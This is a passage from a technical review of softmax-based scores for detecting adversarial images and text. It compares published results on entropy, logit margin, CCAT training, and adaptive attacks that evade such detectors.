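Across the four classifiers, TRIM's accuracy under attack averaged 91.97% on ProGAN and 83.96% on GenImage. The next-best defences were 34 and 29 percentage points behind. TRIM reduced accuracy on clean images by between less than 1 point and 10 points. Some individual results under attack were much weaker. For example, FreqNet reached only 48% on GenImage against AutoAttack, below the 50% expected from guessing.

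Some of the highest accuracies reflect the attack more than the classifier. When Zhang and colleagues trained CNNSpot on ProGAN and tested it on GenImage, the classifier barely worked on the new data, and TRIM was right on 54.8% of clean images but 100% of images after PGD. PGD pushes every image away from its true label, including images that the classifier already gets wrong. If this always leaves the entropy below TRIM's lower limit, TRIM always reverses the prediction and gets the right answer. An attacker who noticed this could stop PGD before the entropy falls that low.

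### TRIM's adaptive tests

Zhang and colleagues tried to produce attacked images with normal entropy by using two milder attacks, PGD at a budget of 1/255 and C&W with no required lead for the wrong class. They calculated average accuracy against these attacks for each of the eight combinations of classifier and data. The averages ranged from 14% to 37% with the entropy stage alone and from 58% to 91% with both stages. For CNNSpot on ProGAN, the average rose from 0.5% without a defence to 19.4% with the entropy stage and 91.5% with both stages.

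The second prediction therefore provides more than half of the improvement in all eight cases. PGD with a smaller budget and C&W with a lower confidence setting happen to avoid the entropy limits, but they don't search for images that keep the same prediction after denoising, so these results don't show how well TRIM would resist an attack that did. Bahat and colleagues had tested that kind of attack against their flip detector, and it nearly always evaded detection at the ordinary temperature.

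The C&W result complicates the claim that small attacks end in near ties. An attack that requires no lead should stop at the boundary, where entropy is highest and TRIM's upper limit would catch it. On CNNSpot and ProGAN, however, the entropy stage was right on only 4.0% of these images, compared with 0.9% for the undefended classifier. At least 95% of the attacked images must therefore have been misclassified with a top probability of about 0.98 or more. CNNSpot may be so steep near the boundary that a single step of the search skips the whole uncertain region. A small change to the image can thus produce a large logit margin, which the upper limit misses.

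### Logits hidden by softmax

An attack can keep raising a logit after the softmax probability has stopped changing. Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018), in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, made a ResNet-50 classify a photograph of an arctic fox as a radio. They produced three altered versions with top logits of about 100, 500 and 4,000, all with a softmax probability of 1. Across the natural images in the ImageNet validation set, the largest logit was about 52, and the largest for the radio class was about 23. The altered images were therefore easy to recognise from their logits, but the top probability did not show how extreme they were.

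Rounding causes part of this loss. In 32-bit arithmetic, the second-highest probability stays positive until the logit margin is around 100, so entropy and the logit margin can still distinguish some outputs whose top probability has rounded to 1. Above that margin, every probability except the top one rounds to zero, and the softmax output is the same for all inputs with the same predicted class. A detector can postpone both kinds of rounding by working with log-probabilities.

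Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so more numerical precision cannot recover all the information in them. For example, adding 1,000 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If an attack raises every logit by the same amount, no score computed from the softmax output will change.

Ozbulak and colleagues also raised two logits at once. In one example, a ResNet-50 gave an apple a probability of 0.95, and the altered versions had higher top logits but lower top probabilities. When two logits are far above the other 998, the confidence depends only on the difference between them and can be as low as just over 0.5. Raising more than two logits would lower it further. The softmax output for an input with extreme logits can therefore look like an ordinary uncertain prediction.

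To see whether the hidden logits mattered, Ozbulak and colleagues made adversarial images with a VGG-16 and tested them on a ResNet-50. The images fooled the second network more often as the attack on the first continued. The first network's confidence did not reflect this increase, since it reached 100% almost immediately in the single-class attack and stayed near 60% throughout the two-class attack. The experiment did not limit how visible the changes to the images were, so it does not show how often such logits occur when the changes must be small.

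In principle, the smaller probabilities can expose the two-class attack. Suppose two of a thousand logits are 500 and 499.6, and the rest are about 0. The top probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40, and the entropy is 0.67, so neither max-softmax nor entropy is extreme. But the reverse divergence KL(u‖p), which depends on the gap between the top logit and the average one, is about 493. For comparison, it would be about 45 with a top logit of 52 and the others near 0. An upper limit on KL(u‖p) would therefore catch this image, provided the tiny probabilities were not rounded to zero. The image would pass under the usual one-sided rule, in which high values count as safe. The check also needs more than two classes, because it relies on the probabilities outside the top two. Ozbulak and colleagues did not test this score.

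### A limit on the largest logit

In a later paper, *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) turned the observation into a detector. For each class, they collected the top logits of correctly classified training images and computed the interquartile range (IQR), which is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The detector flags an image if its top logit exceeds:

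limit for the class = 75th percentile + k × IQR

If the percentiles for a class are 15 and 20, the IQR is 5, and k = 3 gives a limit of 20 + 3 × 5 = 35. Using percentiles requires no assumption about the distribution's shape, and a few unusual training images barely change them. Each class has its own limit because typical logits differ between classes.

With k = 3, the detector flagged at most 0.07% of genuine images on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Ozbulak and colleagues then chose k for each network so that the detector flagged no genuine images, and measured how much of the range of adversarial logits lay above the resulting limit.

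| Data and network | k | Share of the logit range above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 2.2 | 26% |
| CIFAR-10, extended LeNet-5 | 4.9 | 68% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 4.6 | 75% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3.9 | 79% |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 4.9 | 89% |

These percentages show how much of the range of adversarial logits lies above the limit, not how many attacks exceed it. They are therefore not detection rates, although the paper describes them as the approximate proportion of adversarial examples detected. If the limit is 40 and the most extreme adversarial logit is 200, the percentage is 80%, even if every other attacked image has a logit below 40. The percentage also rises if the attacker runs the attack for longer.

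Ozbulak and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows the limit can easily stay below it. They recommend the method as a first check that takes little compute, before a more complex defence. The method needs the logits, so it doesn't work when only the softmax output is available.

### Attacks that aim for typical scores

An attacker who knows which score a detector uses, whichever one in this section it is, can search for images that fool the classifier and also have a typical score. A detector can make such images harder to find, more visibly altered or less common. Hendrycks and Gimpel's constrained trials showed the first two effects for KL divergence from uniform.

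Evading two different detectors can be harder than evading one. Pang and colleagues studied a C&W attack designed to evade a detector based on feature vectors. The images evaded that detector, but their confidence was low enough for a confidence score to detect them. When the attack also required the wrong class to lead by a logit margin of 5, none of the images evaded the feature detector on MNIST or CIFAR-10. A better attack might still evade both.

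Kalita and Singh measured the trade-off for their consistency score by giving the attacker a second goal and varying its weight. This goal was to keep the new prediction stable under the mild image changes that the detector applies.

| Budget | Weight on stability | Attacks that changed the prediction | AUROC of the consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 81% |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 67% |
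| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 9% |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 76% |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 67% |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 5% |

At the highest weight, the detector fails, but the attack also rarely succeeds. The middle weight is more worrying for a defender because, at 8/255, the attack still changes 86% of predictions and the detector's AUROC falls from 76% to 67%. Kalita and Singh did not test stronger adaptive attacks and do not claim that the detector is robust.

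Ma and colleagues found a similar limit when they made the attacker also try to raise entropy. A little weight on entropy made the attack more effective, because the changes that raised entropy also helped to fool the classifier. With too much weight, the two goals conflicted and the attack became weaker.

With many classes, a detector could make the attacker's task harder by checking several softmax scores together. If it checks only max-softmax, the attacker just needs a typical top probability, but if it also checks the margin and entropy, the probabilities of the runner-up and the less likely classes have to look typical too. With two classes, the extra checks add nothing because the top probability determines both the margin and the entropy.

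## Measured comparisons of the scores

Few studies directly compare several softmax scores on the same classifiers. The largest comparison covers natural errors and shows that including the smaller probabilities can make a score worse as well as better.

### Natural errors on 84 ImageNet classifiers

Cattelan and Silva measured how well each score lets a classifier avoid mistakes by declining to answer. Coverage is the share of images the classifier still answers, and risk is its error rate on those images. A good score removes mistakes first, so risk falls quickly as coverage shrinks. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarises this, and smaller is better.

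The area also depends on the classifier's accuracy. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 20% of images. A random score leaves the error rate at 20% whatever the coverage, so its area is 0.20. A perfect score removes every mistake before any correct answer, and its area is about 0.02. To compare classifiers fairly, Cattelan and Silva normalise the area:

NAURC = (AURC − AURC of a perfect score) / (error rate − AURC of a perfect score)

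The NAURC is 0 for a perfect score and 1 for a random one. A score with an area of 0.05 on this classifier has an NAURC of 0.16.

The table gives the NAURC for two of the 84 classifiers. VGG16 is an older network whose max-softmax scores already work well, and EfficientNet-V2-XL is a more accurate one whose max-softmax scores work badly. For the "tuned" columns, Cattelan and Silva used 5,000 labelled images to choose a separate softmax temperature for each score, then tested on the other 45,000.

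| Score | VGG16 | VGG16, tuned | EfficientNet-V2-XL | EfficientNet-V2-XL, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-softmax | 0.184 | 0.184 | 0.440 | 0.196 |
| Probability margin | 0.190 | 0.189 | 0.382 | 0.196 |
| Logit margin | 0.205 | 0.205 | 0.194 | 0.194 |
| Entropy | 0.197 | 0.184 | 0.597 | 0.194 |
| Gini index | 0.186 | 0.184 | 0.449 | 0.196 |

On VGG16, max-softmax was the best score before tuning, and no other score beat it after tuning. On EfficientNet-V2-XL, the logit margin, which uses the top two classes, cut the NAURC by more than half compared with max-softmax. Entropy, which uses all thousand classes, did worse than max-softmax, and its NAURC was closer to that of a random ranking than a perfect one.

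Cattelan and Silva attribute this to underconfidence, the excess probability that some classifiers give to unlikely classes. Suppose the top class has a probability of 0.60 and the other 999 have 0.0004 each. The top class is far ahead of every other class, with a logit margin of 7.3. But the other classes together have a probability of 0.40, which lowers max-softmax to 0.60 and raises entropy to 3.44, five times the entropy of an exact tie between two classes. If the size of this tail varies from image to image for reasons unrelated to mistakes, it adds noise to max-softmax and entropy but not to the logit margin, which depends only on the two largest logits.

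The cause of the underconfidence is still uncertain. Cattelan and Silva suspect training methods that use soft labels, such as label smoothing and mixup. Label smoothing teaches a network to give every wrong class a little probability, and mixup trains it on blends of two images.

As the temperature falls, the tail shrinks and all these scores come to rank inputs as the logit margin does, which is why tuning removes most of the differences. But the temperature has to be chosen for ranking. When Cattelan and Silva instead calibrated the classifier in the usual way, choosing the temperature that best fit the probabilities to the true labels, the NAURC of max-softmax on EfficientNet-V2-XL fell only to 0.351. On VGG16, calibration made the entropy score slightly worse.

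The same pattern holds across the 84 classifiers. For each score, Cattelan and Silva averaged the improvement in NAURC over untuned max-softmax, counting any improvement of 0.01 or less as zero.

| Score | Average gain, untuned | Average gain, tuned temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Max-softmax | 0 | 0.058 |
| Probability margin | 0.020 | 0.056 |
| Logit margin | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| Entropy | 0 | 0.059 |
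| Gini index | 0 | 0.058 |

The zeros for entropy and the Gini index mean that, before tuning, neither beat max-softmax by more than 0.01 on any of the 84 classifiers. The logit margin's average looks much better, but it excludes losses such as the one on VGG16. Cattelan and Silva leave these out because a designer can test a score on labelled images and go back to max-softmax if it does not help.

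Cattelan and Silva's best method, which brings each image's logits to a common size before taking the largest, had an average gain of 0.069 and noticeably improved 58 of the 84 classifiers. They define it on logits, but it needs only the softmax output, because the logarithms of the probabilities differ from the logits by a constant, which the method removes by first subtracting the mean. It therefore uses all K probabilities and still improves on max-softmax. They say it works because it can discard the smallest, least reliable logits.

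No max-softmax threshold brought the error rate of EfficientNet-V2-XL below 5%, but with the normalised score the network could reach an error rate of 2% while still classifying 55.3% of images.

None of these tests involved adversarial inputs. The remedy corrects for too little confidence in correct predictions, so it does not apply to attacks like PGD, which make the model too confident in wrong ones.

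### Three scores against four attacks

Lorenz and colleagues tested sixteen detectors against attacks. Three of them, max-softmax, GEN and KL matching, use only the softmax output of the unaltered network on a single image. GEN is the generalised entropy that gives small probabilities a large weight, and KL matching compares the output with the average output for each predicted class.

The attacks were PGD, DeepFool, the one-step fast sign attack, and a masked form of PGD. Masked PGD changes only a randomly placed square of the image, 8×8 pixels on CIFAR and 60×60 on ImageNet, but the size of the change is unlimited, so people can see it. The budget for PGD and the fast sign attack was 8/255 on the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet. The networks were a ResNet-18 for CIFAR and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The table gives AUROCs, with the usual direction for each score.

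| Data and attack | Max-softmax | GEN | KL matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fast sign | 81.1% | 81.3% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 86.9% | 86.0% | 71.6% |
| CIFAR-10, masked PGD | 74.7% | 74.4% | 62.3% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 43.6% | 41.8% | 60.9% |
| CIFAR-100, fast sign | 85.1% | 87.1% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-100, DeepFool | 65.9% | 65.8% | 59.6% |
| CIFAR-100, masked PGD | 66.2% | 66.6% | 61.3% |
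| CIFAR-100, PGD | 27.0% | 26.0% | 45.8% |
| ImageNet, fast sign | 70.5% | 73.3% | 71.6% |
| ImageNet, DeepFool | 60.8% | 63.0% | 59.3% |
| ImageNet, masked PGD | 22.2% | 12.4% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, PGD | 4.1% | 0.2% | 40.8% |

(Lorenz and colleagues also report a 200-class version of ImageNet and a Swin-T transformer. The figures for the two are identical, almost certainly through a copying error, so the table leaves them out.)

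GEN and max-softmax differ by at most about two percentage points on the CIFAR datasets. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, GEN is two to three points better against DeepFool and the fast sign attack, and four to ten points worse against the two forms of PGD. These larger differences fit the idea that the smaller probabilities carry more information when there are more of them, but the ImageNet test also used a different network, larger images and a smaller budget.

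GEN's AUROC for PGD on ImageNet is near zero because GEN almost always rates PGD inputs as more confident than clean ones. If high confidence counted as suspicious instead, GEN would have an AUROC of 99.8% and max-softmax 95.9%. The full output therefore distinguishes abnormally confident inputs better than the top probability does, probably because GEN still responds to changes in probabilities that are far too small to affect p_(1). A designer could use this only by setting an upper limit on confidence, and an attacker could stop before reaching that limit.

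KL matching appears to perform best against PGD, but its AUROC is still below 50% on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It may have this advantage only because it barely distinguishes extreme confidence from ordinary confidence, which brings its AUROC closer to 50% without helping it detect the attacks.

The results at a fixed false alarm rate confirm this. At thresholds that flagged 5% of clean CIFAR-10 images, the detectors caught these shares of attacked ones:

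| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Max-softmax | GEN | KL matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 60.2% | 55.7% | 19.2% |
| Fast sign | 32.8% | 29.9% | 3.1% |
| Masked PGD | 17.2% | 16.4% | 2.5% |
| PGD | 0.7% | 0.5% | 8.6% |

KL matching gave up most of the detections that max-softmax makes, in exchange for catching fewer than one in ten PGD images.

One of the two Mahalanobis detectors, which is based on feature vectors, did much better on the same images. Its AUROCs against PGD were 82.7% on CIFAR-10, 77.1% on CIFAR-100 and 95.2% on ImageNet. Against DeepFool on CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 81.0%, about 15 points above max-softmax and GEN. None of these attacks was designed to evade a detector. Lorenz and colleagues recommend four levels of testing, the last of which uses adaptive attacks.

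### Several attacks on the same image

Reporting a separate AUROC for each attack assumes that the attacker will use that attack. Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022), in *MEAD*, test the worst case instead. For each clean image, they run a set of attacks under the same type of limit and the same budget, and discard those that fail to change the prediction. The detector counts as successful on the image only if it flags every remaining attack.

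According to Lorenz and colleagues' figures, if an attacker on CIFAR-10 can choose between DeepFool and PGD, max-softmax at the 5% threshold protects fewer than 1% of images, and KL matching protects at most about 9%.

The attacks in MEAD also differ in the objective they maximise. Most attacks maximise the ordinary loss, −log p_y, which usually makes a wrong class very probable. Granese and colleagues added three other objectives: the KL divergence between the clean and attacked outputs, the Fisher–Rao distance between them, and the Gini impurity of the attacked output, which they define as 1 − √(p_1² + … + p_K²). Raising the Gini impurity pushes an image towards the region where the classifier is least certain. The same family of attacks can therefore produce very confident or very uncertain outputs, depending only on the objective.

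They tested five detectors, none of which is a plain softmax score. The closest are feature squeezing and MagNet, which compare the network's predictions for an image and an altered copy. The other three, NSS, LID and KD-BU, learn from attacked images to recognise unusual image statistics or activity inside the network. The table shows the share of clean CIFAR-10 images that each detector flagged when its threshold was set to catch 95% of attacks. Each figure is an average over several limits on how much an attack could change any colour value.

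| Detector | Ordinary loss only | Gini objective only | All objectives together |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | 40.1% | 59.6% | 62.0% |
| LID | 56.8% | 79.7% | 90.8% |
| KD-BU | 92.1% | 95.6% | 96.9% |
| Feature squeezing | 60.1% | 78.8% | 81.1% |
| MagNet | 44.6% | 44.6% | 46.1% |

Testing all objectives together raised every detector's false-alarm rate, by 34 percentage points for LID and by less than 2 for MagNet. Feature squeezing performed worse mainly because of the Gini attacks. When attacks were limited by the sum of the absolute changes to the input, its average AUROC was 92.8% against the ordinary loss, 73.5% against the Gini objective and 75.4% against all objectives together.

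The combined test and the single-attack tests cover different images, so the combined result can exceed the worst single one, which should not happen when the images are the same. An image on which the Gini attack fails is left out of the Gini test but stays in the combined test if another attack succeeds. If the detector then flags all the successful attacks on that image, the image raises the combined score.

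The Gini attack should be easy to detect with softmax scores, because max-softmax, entropy and the Gini index all flag uncertain outputs. Attacks that use the ordinary loss are hard to detect. Combining scores could help in MEAD only if the combination caught attacks with confident outputs and still caught those with uncertain outputs, which the experiment did not test. The attackers also had no knowledge of the detectors, so even this worst case is milder than an adaptive attack.

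### Recent papers

Papers from 2025 and 2026 seldom report the margin, entropy and Gini index as separate baselines for detecting attacks. Kalita and Singh include the logit margin, but both it and max-softmax did worse than their consistency score in every run against PGD.

The same held among the attacked images. When the attacker also tried to keep the prediction stable, the consistency score still separated wrong predictions from correct ones with AUROCs of 79% to 87%, compared with 6% to 50% for max-softmax.

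*AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) reports entropies for attacks on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The average entropy was 0.23 for clean images, 1.12 for the fast sign attack and 1.45 for PGD. These results are not directly comparable with the finding of Li and colleagues that masked PGD images have entropies much like those of clean ones, because the two papers measure different things. The final classifier in *AEGIS* chooses between six categories, clean and five kinds of attack, so its entropy measures uncertainty about the kind of attack. The largest possible value is log 6, or 1.79, compared with 5.30 for the 200 image classes.

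AEGIS reached an average AUROC of 91.8% by running the network on ten altered copies of each image and combining five measurements, including entropy. According to the paper, the final classifier was trained only on clean images, so it is unclear how it learned to identify five kinds of attack. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how well the entropy of an ordinary softmax output detects adversarial inputs.

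### Training a network to doubt attacked images

None of the classifiers so far were trained for detection. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020) changed the training so that max-softmax itself would detect attacks. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to stay confident in the true class for any change to the image within the budget ε. Stutz and colleagues argue that this confidence can't be extended sensibly beyond the budget, so attackers can find confident wrong predictions just outside it. Their method, CCAT, trains the network to become less confident as the change δ grows.

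For an attacked image, the target probabilities are a mixture:

target = λ × (1 for the true class, 0 for the others) + (1 − λ) × (1/K for every class)

λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))^10

Here ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any colour value. With ten classes, an image changed by a tenth of the budget has λ = 0.35, so the target is 0.41 for the true class and 0.065 for each other class. At half the budget, λ is 0.001 and the target is almost uniform. Half of each training batch is clean images with ordinary labels, so the network still learns to be confident on those.

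In these targets, as in B, one class has the highest probability and all the others are equal. For outputs exactly like this, p_(1) determines every other probability, so max-softmax, both margins, entropy, the Gini index and both KL divergences from uniform are rank-equivalent, even with a thousand classes. The closer CCAT's outputs are to these targets, the less the rest of the softmax output can add. The output for a successful attack does not match its target, because a wrong class has the highest probability. But Stutz and colleagues tested only max-softmax, so we can't tell from their results whether another score would have caught more attacks.

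The threshold was chosen using only clean images, so that it rejected at most 1% of those classified correctly. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, it was about 0.6.

Stutz and colleagues used adaptive attacks. Standard PGD lowers the probability of the true class, but a max-softmax detector can catch the result if no wrong class becomes probable enough, so they instead maximised the probability of the most likely wrong class. Their version of PGD kept a step only if it raised that probability, and otherwise tried a smaller one. They ran up to seven attacks with as many as 50 restarts and, for each test image, counted the most confident adversarial version that any attack found.

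The table gives the error rate among images that an attacker can get past the threshold. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a limit of 0.03 is about 8/255. All the networks, including the ordinary ones, could reject images in the same way.

| Attack limit | SVHN, ordinary | SVHN, adversarial training | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
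| Each value by 0.03 (used in training) | 99.9% | 56.0% | 39.1% | 100% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| Each value by 0.06 | 100% | 88.4% | 53.1% | 100% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| ℓ2 change of 2 | 100% | 99.4% | 29.0% | 100% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| ℓ1 change of 24 | 100% | 99.5% | 31.7% | 100% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| 10 pixels | 83.7% | 73.6% | 3.5% | 84.7% | 74.4% | 23.0% |

With ordinary training, a max-softmax threshold offered almost no protection against an attacker who aimed for high confidence. CCAT made the same score useful, especially against kinds of attack not seen in training. On CIFAR-10, however, CCAT did slightly worse than adversarial training against the attack used in training, and it failed almost completely when the perturbation limit was doubled.

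CCAT also kept more of the network's accuracy than adversarial training did. Without rejection, its error rate on clean CIFAR-10 images was 10.1%, compared with 16.6% for adversarial training and 8.3% for ordinary training.

The Mahalanobis detector looked strong in Lorenz and colleagues' tests but did poorly in Stutz and colleagues' test. On CIFAR-10, the error rate was 94.1% at an attack limit of 0.03, even though the attacks targeted only the classifier. The two tests are very different. Lorenz and colleagues averaged over thresholds and ran each attack separately, while Stutz and colleagues allowed few false alarms and let the attacker keep the best of many attempts.

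The number of attempts matters for CCAT too. On SVHN, its error rate was 23.6% for the most successful single run and 39.1% for the worst case over all runs, compared with 52.1% and 56.0% for adversarial training. A test with one run would have put CCAT's advantage at 28.5 percentage points instead of 16.9.

### Confidence after ordinary adversarial training

Adversarial training without CCAT's targets changes confidence much less. On SVHN, Stutz and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network was only slightly less confident on successful attacks than on correctly classified clean images. When they gradually blended a handwritten 2 into a 7, the adversarially trained network stayed highly confident even where the image was neither digit, while CCAT gave nearly uniform probabilities for the images in between.

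Another test started from random noise and adjusted it to raise the network's confidence. On CIFAR-10, 75.0% of the resulting images passed the threshold for an adversarially trained network, compared with 83.3% for an ordinary network and none for CCAT. On MNIST, every such image passed for both the ordinary and the adversarially trained network.

Text classifiers show a similarly small effect. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, attacked networks that label film reviews as positive or negative. The ordinary network's top probability averaged 97.1% on clean reviews and 86.0% on attacked ones. With one form of adversarial training, the averages were 97.6% and 87.3%. Unlike PGD on images, these attacks lowered confidence, perhaps because they swap whole words and have less control over the output.

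### Thresholds chosen on the test attack

A designer who knows the attack can choose both the threshold and the direction of a score to suit it, but the results can be misleading. In Lorenz and colleagues' ImageNet figures, flagging high values of max-softmax gives an AUROC of 95.9% against PGD. The same rule gives 39.2% against DeepFool and 29.5% against the fast sign attack, both worse than guessing.

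Detectors that learn from examples have the same weakness. In a small two-dimensional experiment, Granese and colleagues trained one detector on attacks that used the ordinary loss. Its accuracy was 71% on those attacks and 62% on attacks that used the Gini objective. A detector trained on the Gini attacks fell from 87% to 63% when tested on the ordinary-loss attacks. Training on both kinds gave 66.3% on the ordinary-loss attacks and 79.8% on the Gini attacks, which was better than training only on the other kind but worse than training only on the kind being tested.

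Setting the threshold on clean images avoids this problem, but the false-alarm rate still affects the result. *Selective and Features based Adversarial Example Detection* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) set its detector's thresholds to reject 10% of clean images, ten times the share that Stutz and colleagues allowed. The detector, which trains extra networks on the classifier's last layers, was at least 89.8% accurate against every attack except PGD, for which average accuracy was as low as 65%. Against high-confidence attacks, its accuracy was 100% on MNIST but 56% on CIFAR-10.

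Some common measures also require knowledge of the attack. MEAD, for example, reports false alarm rates at the threshold that catches 95% of attacked images. This is a fair way to compare detectors, but a defender who has not seen the attack cannot find that threshold.

### Extreme confidence and failed attacks

A network can also seem robust because the attack fails to find existing adversarial inputs. Many attacks try small changes and keep those that lower the probability of the true class. If the network gives its predicted class a probability of almost exactly 1 whatever the input, nearly every change seems to have no effect, so the search has nothing to guide it.

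Raina and colleagues produced this effect deliberately by dividing a text classifier's logits by a very small temperature. This changes no predictions, so every adversarial input for the original network still works. They also produced the effect by accident when they normalised the gradients during training. The table shows accuracy on film reviews under an attack that replaces words. In the last column, the attacker chose a temperature that brought the network's confidence back to a sensible range, found adversarial reviews for that version, and used them on the original network.

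| Network | Average top probability, clean | Accuracy under attack | After the attacker adjusts the temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.1% | 20.4% | not needed |
| Ordinary, very low temperature | 99.98% | 59.3% | 20.5% |
| Adversarial training (PGD), normalised gradients | 99.96% | 64.5% | 25.2% |
| Adversarial training (DDi), normalised gradients | 99.97% | 61.1% | 23.1% |

The low temperature seemed to triple accuracy under attack, but the gain disappeared once the attacker corrected for the temperature. The adversarially trained networks kept only a few points of their gain. Extremely low confidence also produced an apparent gain, though a smaller one. Ordinary calibration was not enough to remove it, so the attacker had to search for the temperature that made the attack most successful.

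Training at a high temperature gave a more lasting benefit because it tends to push the network's logits further apart, and the gap remains when an attacker later changes the temperature. Even after the attacker's adjustment, a training temperature of 200 raised accuracy under the same attack from 21.4% to 31.5%, while accuracy on clean reviews fell by one percentage point.

Lowering the softmax temperature can improve a detector's ranking of natural errors, and it made Bahat and colleagues' flip detector harder to evade. Some of that difficulty could arise because the softmax output barely changes with the input at low temperature, which makes adversarial images harder for the attack to find even if they exist. To check this for any low-temperature softmax detector, one can search for adversarial images at several temperatures and then test them all on the detector at the temperature it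 uses in normal operation.
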